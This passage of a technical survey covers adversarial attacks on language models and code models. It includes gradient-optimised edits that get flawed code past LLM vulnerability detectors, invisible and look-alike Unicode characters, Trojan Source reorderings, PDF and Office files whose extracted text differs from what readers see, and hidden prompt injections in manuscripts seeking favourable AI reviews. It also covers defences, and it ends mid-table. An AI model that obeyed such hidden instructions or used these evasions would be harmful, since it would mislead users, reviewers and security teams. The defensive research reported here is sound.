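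Imitating a chosen programmer was harder. Among 20 of the programmers, an attacker with two samples of the target's code succeeded in 77% of attempts against one model and 81% against the other. Without samples, the success rates were 71% and 69%. In a study, 15 participants found it hard to tell altered code from unaltered code.

In 2020 Noam Yefet, Uri Alon and Eran Yahav used a model's gradients to choose new variable names and to insert unused code. An attack designed only to fool the model can produce names that no programmer would write. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, therefore also required new names to look natural to human judges. Their attack uses a language model to find names that fit the surrounding code and keeps those closest in meaning to the original.

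This requirement limits the attacker. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compares several such attacks and reports that the more effective ones generally produce less natural code. As with disguised apps, this matters more if a person will inspect the code.

### Vulnerability detectors

Some software teams use a language model to automatically block code that seems to contain a security flaw. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) consider an attacker whose code such a model has flagged and who wants to get it accepted without removing the flaw. They assume that no person reviews the code.

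They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and tested six language models as detectors. Each edit used a string of characters as a variable name, a comment or part of unused code. For each kind of edit, they used the gradients of a seventh model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to find one string that pushed that model towards the answer "benign" on ten functions. They then inserted the same string into the functions that each detector had correctly flagged.

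Sun and colleagues checked the altered code by running a parser on all 5,000 functions and a compiler on 1,434 that could be compiled on their own. After renaming, 90.9% of the 1,434 still compiled, and after every other kind of edit, all of them did. The researchers don't claim to have confirmed identical behaviour, because most datasets of vulnerable functions lack the surrounding program needed to run them. They rely instead on the argument that the edits preserve behaviour by construction, since comments and unreachable code never run.

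The first column of figures shows how many vulnerable functions each model detected before the attack. The next five show how many of those detections each edit reversed, and the last shows how many survived all five edits.

| Detector | Detected before | New variable name | Comment | Disabled block | Unused macro | Unreachable branch | Survived all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 0.6% |
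| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% | 0.3% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 5.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 56.0% |

(A macro is a named shorthand that the compiler expands, and a disabled block is code that it has instructions to skip.)

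Testers need to try several edits. StarCoder2-15B resisted four almost completely, but the unused macro reversed 86.8% of its detections. Renaming looks like the weakest edit in the table, partly because the new name came from a different model. When Sun and colleagues optimised the name directly against CodeAstra, renaming's success rate rose from 4.7% to 85.4%. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it rose from 26.9% to 92.6%, after about 20 hours of computation on one high-end chip.

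The search also makes the strings effective. In one test, the optimised string reversed 91.5% of detections, while random text in comments reversed only 13.2%. A team that tested its detector only with random edits would probably conclude that it was fairly robust.

Some of these detectors offered little protection even before the attack. CodeAstra flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 70% of a separate set of harmless ones, so it seems to have done no better than chance. GPT-5-mini, which resisted the attack best, flagged 54.4% of the harmless functions. StarCoder2-15B's detection rate of 99% may also come from flagging almost everything. The experiment shows that text with no effect on the program can change these models' answers, but it is a poor measure of how much protection a good detector would lose.

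Hort and colleagues' results need the same caution. They applied the 16 edits that had passed their check to 2,732 functions, and the predictions of two older detectors changed 49% of the time. These detectors were right on about 63% and 65% of the functions, while always answering "not vulnerable" would have been right on roughly 54%. The researchers had hoped that taking a vote among the predictions for rewritten copies would improve accuracy, but no vote beat the better detector.

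Wu and colleagues tested misleading edits that people had devised without any search, such as giving a function a name that suggests it is safe or adding a safety check that doesn't fix the flaw. These edits preserve the correct label, but an added check can change what the program does. They tested six language models and UniXcoder, a smaller model they had trained for the task, on samples of vulnerable and harmless C and C++ functions.

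Misleading function names and false safety checks worked on all the models, while renaming variables generally failed. Averaged over the edits, accuracy fell by 4.4% (GPT-4o) to 19.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), relative to accuracy on the original code. Gemini had the best score of the six language models on the original code, and the researchers found little overall link between accuracy on that code and robustness.

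GPT-4o lost the least accuracy in Wu and colleagues' test, yet only 13% of its detections survived Sun and colleagues' edits. Wu and colleagues averaged the loss over a handful of fixed edits, whereas Sun and colleagues counted a detection as lost if any of five optimised edits reversed it, which is closer to what an attacker would try. GPT-4o's average loss was also small partly because it did badly on some of the original samples and had little accuracy to lose.

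The content of comments can also mislead. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that false but plausible comments made language-model detectors miss most of the flaws they would otherwise have reported.

### Code search

A code search engine usually computes an embedding for every piece of code in advance. When a programmer types a query, the engine embeds it too and ranks the code by similarity. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who wants unrelated or malicious code to rank highly for a particular query. The attacker publishes the code in an open repository and waits for the search engine to index it.

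Their attack only renames things. It replaces every occurrence of a name with the same new name, gives different things different names and leaves the shape of the syntax tree alone. The requirement for consistency affects the search itself. Suppose that part of a name occurs in k places. Let e be the embedding of that part, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and gj the gradient of the similarity at the j-th place. Then the replacement changes the similarity by approximately

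(e′ − e) · (g1 + g2 + … + gk).

This is the same kind of approximation as in the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker has to choose a single replacement for all k places. The attack also favours replacements that resemble words in the query and preserves naming conventions such as underscores between words.

Wang and colleagues computed the renamings on CodeT5+, a small open model, and tested them on larger ones. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so 100% means the right answer always comes first. For each Python query, they altered 10% of the irrelevant candidates. The score of Voyage-code-3, a commercial model, fell from 87.1% to 9.5%, and the other three models ended below 6%.

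That test favours the attacker, because every query had its own pool with many snippets altered to match it. In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 snippets, and one altered snippet targeted each query. CodeT5+ still dropped from 79.0% to 40.8%, but two larger models dropped by only 12 and 14 percentage points. The right answer usually stayed in the top five, so a programmer who looked past the first result would probably find it.

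The renamings also misled general language models that read the candidates directly. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the function that matched a description, after applying the renamings to two of the wrong candidates. Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages. When the attack ignored naming conventions, accuracy fell by only 2 to 6 points, even though this version raised embedding similarity slightly more. Natural names can therefore help an attacker even if no person reads the code, because a capable language model may also discount code that looks odd.

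### Putting code into a standard form

If behaviour-preserving edits shouldn't affect the answer, a defender can try to undo them before the model sees the code. Let N be a procedure that renames the variables to v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance. If x′ is a copy of x with different variable names, then N(x) and N(x′) are the same text, so

f(N(x)) = f(N(x′))

for any model f. This is a certificate against renaming, and it holds however many variables the attacker renames. It doesn't cover other edits. For example, swapping the order of two declarations changes which variable becomes v1.

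Wu and colleagues suggest standardising names as a defence for models that translate code, but they did not test it. Standardising removes the information that names carry. For example, `marks[i] < limit` becomes `v1[v5] < v3`, which no longer shows that the program is about marks, so a search for "count marks below a limit" would have much less to match. In a vulnerability detector, a name such as `user_input` can show which data an attacker might control.

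Wang and colleagues tried to remove the weakness through training, and their results suggest how much search relies on names. When they trained CodeT5+ only to resist their attack, the share of queries with the right answer in the top five fell from 88.0% to 42.6%. When they mixed in ordinary search training, that share recovered to 89.4%, and the model resisted the existing attacks well. But a new attack computed on the retrained model worked almost as well as the original attack had on the original model.

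Another defence is to remove comments and the instructions that define macros or disable blocks. When Sun and colleagues did this, the success of those three edits fell to zero, but renaming and unreachable branches still worked. Removing this text also changed answers on code that nobody had attacked. For example, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 1,685 of the vulnerable functions instead of 1,552. That was an improvement, but it shows that the model had been relying on text that never runs.

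Accurate comments can help a detector. The function above is safe only if n is the length of the list, and a developer might note in a comment that every caller ensures this. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments because earlier research found that comments improve detection. In their tests, removing only the claims that the visible code couldn't confirm worked better, as did having the model analyse the code without comments first. Telling the model to distrust comments helped little.

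Removing unused code is easy when the condition on a branch is plainly false, and compilers do it routinely. An attacker can instead use a condition that is always false but hard to prove false, as Pierazzi and colleagues did in their Android attack. A defender could also analyse the compiled program, which usually contains no comments and few of the original names, but malware detectors that analyse executables have their own weaknesses.

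Other defences keep the information and try to make the model less sensitive to it. Sun and colleagues ran a detector on five copies of each function, with up to two variables renamed at random in each, and took a vote. Against optimised names, this only lowered the attack's success rate on CodeAstra from 85.4% to 82.7%. One likely reason is that renaming up to two variables at random often misses the one that carries the attacker's string, whereas a standard form always replaces that string.

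They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five edits and then computed new strings against the retrained model. Attacks through comments and disabled blocks almost stopped working, but renaming's success rate rose from 43.5% to 89.6%. The share of detections that survived every edit rose only from 0.13% to 3.88%, and the model detected fewer flaws in unaltered code.

Quiring and colleagues ran all their files through an automatic formatter before training their authorship models. The models still identified about nine authors in ten, so they didn't need layout. But authorship models rely heavily on a programmer's choice of names, loops and library functions to tell people apart. Standardising those choices would stop an attacker from forging them, but it would also remove much of the evidence the models use.

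## Text with invisible and look-alike characters

Some edits to text change the model's input but leave every word looking the same, unlike renaming a variable, which visibly changes the code. These edits work because computers store text as numbers, and different sequences of numbers can look identical on a screen.

### Code points, glyphs and tokens

Unicode, the standard behind most modern text, gives each character a number called a *code point*. People usually write it in base 16 after "U+", so the letter a is U+0061. The UTF-8 encoding stores each code point as one to four bytes. To display text, software looks up each character's shape, or *glyph*, in a font.

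The Latin a and the first letter of the Cyrillic alphabet (U+0430) are different characters that look alike in most fonts. Characters that look the same or nearly the same are called *homoglyphs*. Other characters have no visible glyph, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks where a line may break.

When a language model receives text, a *tokenizer* splits the stored text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and passes their numbers to the model. The model never uses the glyphs. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) points out that any tokenizer will give different tokens for two strings that look alike but have different code points, because the same tokens can't represent different bytes.

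Suppose a simplified tokenizer has one token for the whole word "bakery" and otherwise uses one token per byte. All three versions in this table appear on screen as "bakery".

| Version | Code points (U+) | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0062 0061 006B 0065 0072 0079 | 6 | 1 |
| Cyrillic letter in place of a | 0062 0430 006B 0065 0072 0079 | 7 | 7 |
| Zero-width space after k | 0062 0061 006B 200B 0065 0072 0079 | 9 | 9 |

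Real tokenizers also have tokens for common word fragments, so they would usually split the altered versions into fewer tokens. The model would still receive an unfamiliar sequence in place of a common word.

### Bad Characters

Fraudsters were using look-alikes by July 2000, when someone registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, to collect PayPal passwords. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied what such tricks do to language software. They tested four kinds of change:

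- *Invisible characters* add code points that have no visible glyph.
- *Homoglyphs* replace a character with a look-alike.
- *Reorderings* use control characters that Unicode provides for mixing left-to-right scripts with right-to-left ones, such as Hebrew and Arabic. The attacker stores the letters in a different order and uses the controls to make them display in the original one.
- *Deletions* add a character followed by a backspace. The display shows neither, but the model receives both. Copying text from a screen usually loses the deleted character, so the attacker generally has to send the stored text directly to the model.

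The attacker was allowed zero to five injections. Each injection was a single invisible character, a single homoglyph, a deletion pair of two characters or a reordering that added ten characters. The attacker had only black-box access to the model and used an evolutionary search, which started with 32 random candidates and improved them for up to ten rounds. A longer search would probably have found stronger attacks.

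Boucher and colleagues attacked five open models and three commercial services. On English-to-French translation, quality fell further each time the budget increased. Attacks computed against Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa. In one example, replacing a Latin a in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter made Google Translate return the Russian word for "father". Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity detector by up to 75%.

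In other tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular answer. With five injections, the best attacks succeeded up to 80.0% of the time on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, 90.2% on a model that labels names in text and 79.2% on an emotion classifier. These figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success. The first test targeted each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of attempts would have succeeded without any change to the text. In the test on names, a single wrongly labelled token counted as a success.

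Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector, the name model or the emotion classifier. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers discarded them or that the training data included them. But adding 250 invisible characters to a Google search for "The meaning of life" reduced the number of results from about 990 million to none. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used encoding changes to manipulate results on both Google and Bing.

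### No visible change, but many new tokens

One way to measure the visible change is to render both strings and compare the images pixel by pixel. If the added characters are invisible, the difference is zero in every Lp norm. Each added character counts as 1 in edit distance, the measure used in the certificates for Windows files. The effect on tokens can be much larger, because one insertion can break up a word.

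Invisible and look-alike characters can push part of a document past a model's input limit. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) used a detector that read at most 512 tokens. This limit truncated 5.2% of unaltered texts, 87.3% of texts with homoglyphs and 99.4% of texts with zero-width spaces.

The budget of five injections was an experimental choice. An attacker can add hundreds of invisible characters without the reader seeing a difference, although a program that counts characters would detect them immediately. Invisibility depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three.

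Synonym attacks, by contrast, visibly change the text but must preserve its meaning. Anyone who compares "The bakery opens at eight" with "The bakehouse opens at eight" can see the new word, but a reader who never saw the original may notice nothing odd if the synonym is well chosen. Neither pixel differences nor edit distance can measure whether the meaning is preserved. "The bakery opens at night" is closer to the original in letters but gives customers the wrong time. Researchers therefore use another model to score similarity of meaning, or ask people.

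Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared the two approaches on nine detectors of AI-written text. Their synonym attack replaced a median of 21% of the words, and the altered texts scored 0.92 for similarity of meaning, where identical texts score 1. At a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts, one detector, Binoculars, caught 74% of AI texts before the attack and 30% afterwards. Cleaning the characters did nothing to reverse the synonym attack. A program can delete invisible characters without interpreting the sentence, but it can't determine whether the original word was "bakery" or "bakehouse".

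### Trojan Source

The same control characters can make source code display in a different order from the one the compiler reads. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, consider an attacker who contributes code to a project and wants to get a security flaw past a human reviewer.

If someone stores the letters a, b and c between two such controls, the screen can show c, b, a. Most compilers reject these controls in the middle of an instruction but accept them inside comments and quoted text. Controls placed there can rearrange how the whole line is displayed, so that part of a comment looks like code or part of the code like a comment. In one example, the reviewer sees a check that the user is an administrator, but the check is inside a comment and never runs. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

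Here the attacker deceives the person but not the machine, which reads the real program. A language model that receives the stored characters should read them in the same order as the compiler, so it could help catch the attack. But AI coding tools often ask a person to approve a command before it runs, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the person may approve a command that differs from the one on screen.

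The researchers gave software suppliers 99 days to prepare before they announced the attack in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021). Nine of the 19 suppliers they contacted committed to a patch. The responses differed a good deal:

| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Reports an error |
| GCC, a C and C++ compiler | Gives a warning by default |
| LLVM, another compiler project | Added checks to a separate code checker, to avoid slowing the compiler |
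| Java | No change, because its team considers this a problem for editors |
| Visual Studio Code | Shows the controls and possible homoglyphs |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses |
| GitHub | Shows the controls and a warning banner |
| GitLab | Shows the controls and possible homoglyphs |
| Bitbucket | Shows the controls |

Suppliers disagreed about who should provide protection. Boucher and Anderson favour building it into compilers because that covers everyone who builds the code, whichever editor they use.

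### Newer models and detectors

Recent chatbots can often read altered text, partly because they recognise the intended text. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with look-alikes to try to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini still easily answered a well-known question with nearly all its letters replaced.

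Changing a number worked better. In a textbook puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, the researchers replaced the 8 with an unusual character that people read as 6. Gemini still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons, apparently because it supplied the 8 from memory. On 69 questions, the researchers needed an average of fewer than two attempts and about three changed characters to get a wrong answer from either chatbot. They could reword each question first and keep trying until the model failed, so these figures show what a determined question-setter can achieve, not the effect of random look-alikes.

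*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moderate Chinese posts with altered characters. It split characters into their visible parts or replaced parts with similar symbols from other scripts. The changes are visible, but the characters remain easy to read. Two people who saw them without context identified 99.13% correctly.

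After the changes, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the acceptable ones. They still classified correctly 75.7% of the posts they had got right before. But overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so the changes probably also corrected many wrong decisions. Altering the words that made a post harmful hurt the models' performance more than altering the words around them.

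Invisible and look-alike characters can make detectors of AI-written text miss AI texts or flag human ones. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike characters, called homoglyphs, on a detector built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The detector missed 13% of AI texts when 5% of characters were replaced and 41% when 20% were replaced. Replacing more than 20% made no further difference. In Shill and Nandi's tests, invisible zero-width characters made one simple detector flag 98% of human texts as AI-written, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Someone who copies text from a page that contains such characters could therefore be falsely accused of using AI.

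Invisible characters can also carry a message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid instructions in trivia questions and tested whether five OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.2, would follow them. Without tools or hints, the models did so at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. When the model had the tool and the prompt explained the encoding, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. An attacker who controls only a document normally can't add that explanation to the prompt.

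### Cleaning the characters

A defender can remove invisible characters before the text reaches the tokenizer. Like standardising variable names, this works no matter how many characters the attacker added. In Shill and Nandi's tests, cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts containing zero-width characters, and all nine detectors performed as they had before the attack.

Homoglyphs are harder to undo. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's standard *normalisation* procedures, which convert equivalent characters to a common form. The mildest common one, NFC, combines a letter and a separate accent into a single accented character that looks the same. A stronger one, NFKC, also merges characters that differ in appearance, so 5² becomes 52. Neither turns the Cyrillic letter into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so the defender needs a separate table of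 look-alikes.

Shill and Nandi tried a table of 47 look-alikes chosen to match the attack, and Unicode's full list:

| Table | Entries | Unaltered documents it changed | Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 47 | 3% | 0 of 9 |
| Full | 1,861 | 15% | 4 of 9 |

The small table restored detection of texts with homoglyphs to between 86% and 104% of its original level. The full list removed more of the substituted characters but did no better, at 80% to 105%. This list maps several characters to the same letter, so it can turn a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l.

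These drawbacks are for English text. Nearly all the entries in the small table convert Cyrillic or Greek letters to Latin ones, so applying it to a Russian newspaper would damage ordinary words throughout. The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) also strips accents, turning "résumé" into "resume". That detector worked best when its developers cleaned only the texts it had to classify. Cleaning the training data as well removed altered examples it could have learned from.

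Removing every invisible character can damage legitimate text. Thai, Khmer and Myanmar don't put visible spaces between words, and can use zero-width spaces to mark the boundaries. Graves warns that removing all zero-width characters can break Indic scripts and emoji. A family emoji, for example, can be several emoji linked by invisible joiners, and without them it appears as separate people. Even neighbouring languages can need different rules, and *grapheme-kit* (2026) has separate ones for Tamil and Sinhala. Graves recommends filtering the patterns that carry hidden messages instead of whole categories of characters.

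### Right-to-left text and mixed scripts

Banning all direction controls in source code would stop the Trojan Source reorderings, but it would also affect programmers who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic. Boucher and Anderson suggest banning only controls that lack a matching end marker, since a properly closed control can't rearrange code outside its comment or quoted text.

GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for unclosed text-direction controls and found 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms. Some came from badly formed text in right-to-left languages, but the researchers suspect that faulty programming tools produced most of them. The search flagged fewer than one change in 134,000, so most projects could check every warning. A team working in Arabic or Hebrew would probably see more warnings.

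A defender can also reject words that mix scripts. Boucher and Anderson made pairs of functions whose names differed only in whether the H was Latin or Cyrillic, and the attack worked in 10 of the 12 languages they tested. Rust's compiler accepted the program but warned about the mixed scripts. The rule has to apply to individual words or names, because a Russian sentence may properly include an English brand name. Even then it misses some look-alikes, because Cyrillic has letters that resemble c, o and a, so "cocoa" can be written entirely in Cyrillic.

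### Reading the rendered text

Boucher and colleagues also tried giving the model only what a person would see. They rendered each sentence as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) and passed the result to the translation model. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

The OCR software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. It made more mistakes on homoglyphs, so the defence weakened as the attacker added more of them. Better OCR would reduce both problems, but every text would still need extra processing. OCR programs can also insert invisible zero-width spaces inconsistently, so *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans text from scanned books, removes them.

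## Documents read by language models

A budget spreadsheet can display a total of $1,000 when the cell stores 1,000,000, because its number format makes Excel show the value in thousands, a common way to present large figures. When someone uploads the file to a chat assistant, a program called an extractor usually converts it to text for the language model, and most extractors pass on the stored 1,000,000 rather than the displayed $1,000. A filter that looks for hidden text or instructions will find nothing wrong, because the file contains neither.

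Li uses this example to explain how Office files can mislead a model. The extractor is separate from Excel and has its own rules for which parts of the file to include, whether to apply display settings such as number formats, and how to order items side by side on the page. Developers could give the model pictures of the pages instead, but Li estimates this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text.

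Someone who compared the model's answer with the spreadsheet would probably notice the error. The risk is greater when one person approves a document and someone else acts on the model's answer.

### Comparing two views of one file

Measuring the distance from an original, as research on images does, works badly for the spreadsheet. Suppose an attacker takes a genuine million-dollar budget and changes only the number format. The extractor returns the same text, so the distance between the old and new model inputs is zero, but a human reader sees a thousandth of the true amount. If the attacker writes the file from scratch, as a spammer can, there is no original to measure from.

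Liu and Ming, who study the same problem in PDFs, compare two views of a single file. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in document D, and let Xe(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces. They define two properties:

- *Soundness* means that Xe(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- *Completeness* means that Xe(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the user's task.

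A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. The spreadsheet violates both properties because its extracted text contains a false total and omits the visible one.

These properties don't limit the size of a change. Removing the word "not" can break them, while adding a long list of page numbers may leave them intact. Whether they hold also depends on the task. A model needs the pressure limit in a pump manual's footer to explain how to run the pump safely, but not to report the manual's title. Two views can also agree on something false, so a forged invoice passes if it stores and displays the same wrong total.

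### Split-view PDFs

To find disagreements systematically, Liu and Ming used a language model to search a machine-readable index of the PDF standard for places where programs might reasonably differ. They turned the results into 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs. The extracted text differed between programs in 72 groups. After they merged groups with the same cause and kept only those in which the page looked stable, 25 gaps between displayed and extracted text remained.

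| Family | Gaps | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file supplies separate text for searching and copying, which differs from the letters on the page |
| Hidden text | 11 | The extractor reads text that the page doesn't visibly show, for example because it is transparent or covered |
| Reading order | 3 | The extractor follows the order of drawing commands, not the layout |
| Font decoding | 8 | Font information is missing or ambiguous, and extractors have different fallback rules |

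A filter that deletes invisible text leaves 14 of these gaps open, because only one family of gaps involves hidden text. Even within that family, OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in safety filters, blocked only 3 of the 11 gaps.

Liu and Ming tested 16 programs and conversion tools that process PDFs. The number of gaps affecting each ranged from 9 for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google Chrome. Acrobat's count is low partly because it produced errors on several font tests, which Liu and Ming did not count as disagreements.

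They then sent one-page PDFs to seven commercial language-model services and asked for a summary or a short answer. The extracted text contained false claims or wrong answers but no instructions. A gap counted as exposed if it changed the model's answer at least once in ten calls, and most exposed gaps changed it at least eight times. The number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. In 1,260 control runs with the same visible content but no gap, no model gave the attacker's answer.

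The results depended mainly on the software that prepares a PDF for the model:

| Comparison | Exposed gaps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 through OpenAI, then through Microsoft Azure | 21, then 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its programming interface, then in web chat | 15, then 19 |
| Gemini 3 through its programming interface, then in web chat | 12, then 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through the same interface | The same 15 for each |

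The same gaps affected all three Claude models, even though the models differ in capability. Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem, because a desktop program still has to extract the text. Two popular desktop programs, Ollama and LM Studio, had 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

### Office documents

Commercial services don't reveal the text that their models receive, so Liu and Ming had to infer the role of extraction from comparisons like these. Li observed extraction directly in ten open-source extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. An Office file is an archive of linked parts, and text can appear in many places, which Li calls channels. Li put a unique marker in each tested channel, ran the extractors and searched their output for the markers.

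In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what the Office program displays by default. In 19 of these, extractors added text that a reader doesn't see, such as speaker notes and hidden rows, and in the other 12 they omitted visible text, such as footers and footnotes. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text, while Word extractors mostly omitted it. On a test slide, four of the five PowerPoint extractors extracted the right words but put the text boxes in the wrong order.

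Most of these features are ordinary. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 56% of Word documents had footers, and 7% of spreadsheets had number formats that substantially changed a displayed value. A scanner that flagged every document with such a feature would mostly flag harmless ones.

Li built five attacks from these disagreements and tested them in October 2026 on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which choose and run tools on the user's files. An attack succeeded if the model accepted the false reading in its response without mentioning a discrepancy. The table classifies each attack by Liu and Ming's two properties and gives its success rate over 80 trials.

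| Attack | Reader sees | Extractor returns | Property broken | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | No security certificate | A claim to have one | Soundness | 65% |
| Missing footer | Limit of 80 psi | No limit | Completeness | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | Both | 88% |
| Slide order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | Both | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | Both | 61% |

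Every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. The attacks' overall success rates ranged from 22% against Google's coding agent Antigravity to 100% against the Gemini chat assistant. The number format misled all four chat assistants in every trial.

The coding agents' results differed because of how they read the file. GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex used standard extraction, and the attacks succeeded in more than 80% of their trials. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and inspected the parts, which reduced the rate to 24% and 22%. The rate for Claude's chat assistant was 80%, much higher than for Claude Code, but Li asked the chat assistants only for a summary, while the agents got requests suited to each document, such as finding the total on an invoice. Each attack used essentially one document, so the percentages measure how reliably that document worked, not how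 many similar documents would.

Li removed these complications in a separate experiment by giving three models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, only extracted text and a question. All three gave the attacker's answer in every trial of the four attacks tested when the text came from an ordinary extractor, and the correct answer every time when it came from a clean version of the document. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items in the budget, but the extractor had ignored their number formats too, so their sum matched the inflated total. A more capable model couldn't have recovered the displayed amount from that text alone.

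### From masked fonts to hidden instructions

Researchers were exploiting differences between a document's displayed and stored text well before people uploaded documents to chatbots. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) used fonts that display one letter where the file stores another. A person sees a normal paper, while software that extracts the stored text gets different words or gibberish.

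The researchers tested the attack on three kinds of service. Some conferences assign papers to reviewers by comparing the words in a submission with those in each reviewer's publications, so an author who changes enough stored keywords can steer a paper towards a friendly reviewer. The researchers tested this on a reconstruction of one conference's system, with 114 reviewers and 100 papers. They also got copied text past Turnitin, a plagiarism checker. Because a similarity score of zero would look suspicious, they left enough text unmasked to score 5 to 15%. They also submitted masked papers to four search engines, and the attack worked on Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo but not on Google.

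These services only matched words, but language models also follow instructions, so an attacker can hide a request in a document instead of a false fact. This is a form of prompt injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes how job applicants put instructions in white text in their résumés to influence automated screening. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported similar instructions in 17 preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

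Lin found an eighteenth paper containing instructions to language models. Ten of the eighteen contained a request for a positive review, three a request for a recommendation to accept, and two both. The other three contained a detailed outline for a favourable review with only minor criticisms. Several papers had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. There were probably more cases, since authors could have removed the instructions before posting their papers publicly.

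Lin cites an experiment in which this kind of manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

One author defended hidden instructions that request a favourable review as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a trap doesn't have to benefit the author, since the instruction could request something obviously out of place instead. *Publication Ethics*, the policy of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, allows hidden instructions that only detect AI use. Using them to seek a favourable review is misconduct even if reviewers aren't allowed to use language models, just as offering a bribe is misconduct even if reviewers aren't allowed to accept one.

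In 2026, the conference's organisers themselves added a hidden instruction to every submitted PDF to catch reviewers who broke the rules on using language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The instruction told a language model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion. They identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that were written with language models by reviewers who had agreed not to use them, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. A perfect detector of hidden instructions would have flagged every PDF, so a detector's warning alone can't show who added the text or why.

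### How the defences compare

Two of the defences look for hidden instructions. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) compares suspicious text with an image of the page, and *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark and a detector trained on it. Liu and Ming's scanner looks for PDF structures that can make the text a person sees differ from the text software extracts, while Li's Prism reconstructs what a person would see in an Office file. A service can also avoid text extraction by reading images of the pages. The teams used different files and tasks, so readers can't rank the defences by the percentages in the table.

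| Defence | Result on attacks | False alarms | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | Found hidden instructions in all 113 real files | 3 of 3,257 papers (0.09%) | About 68 seconds for a paper |
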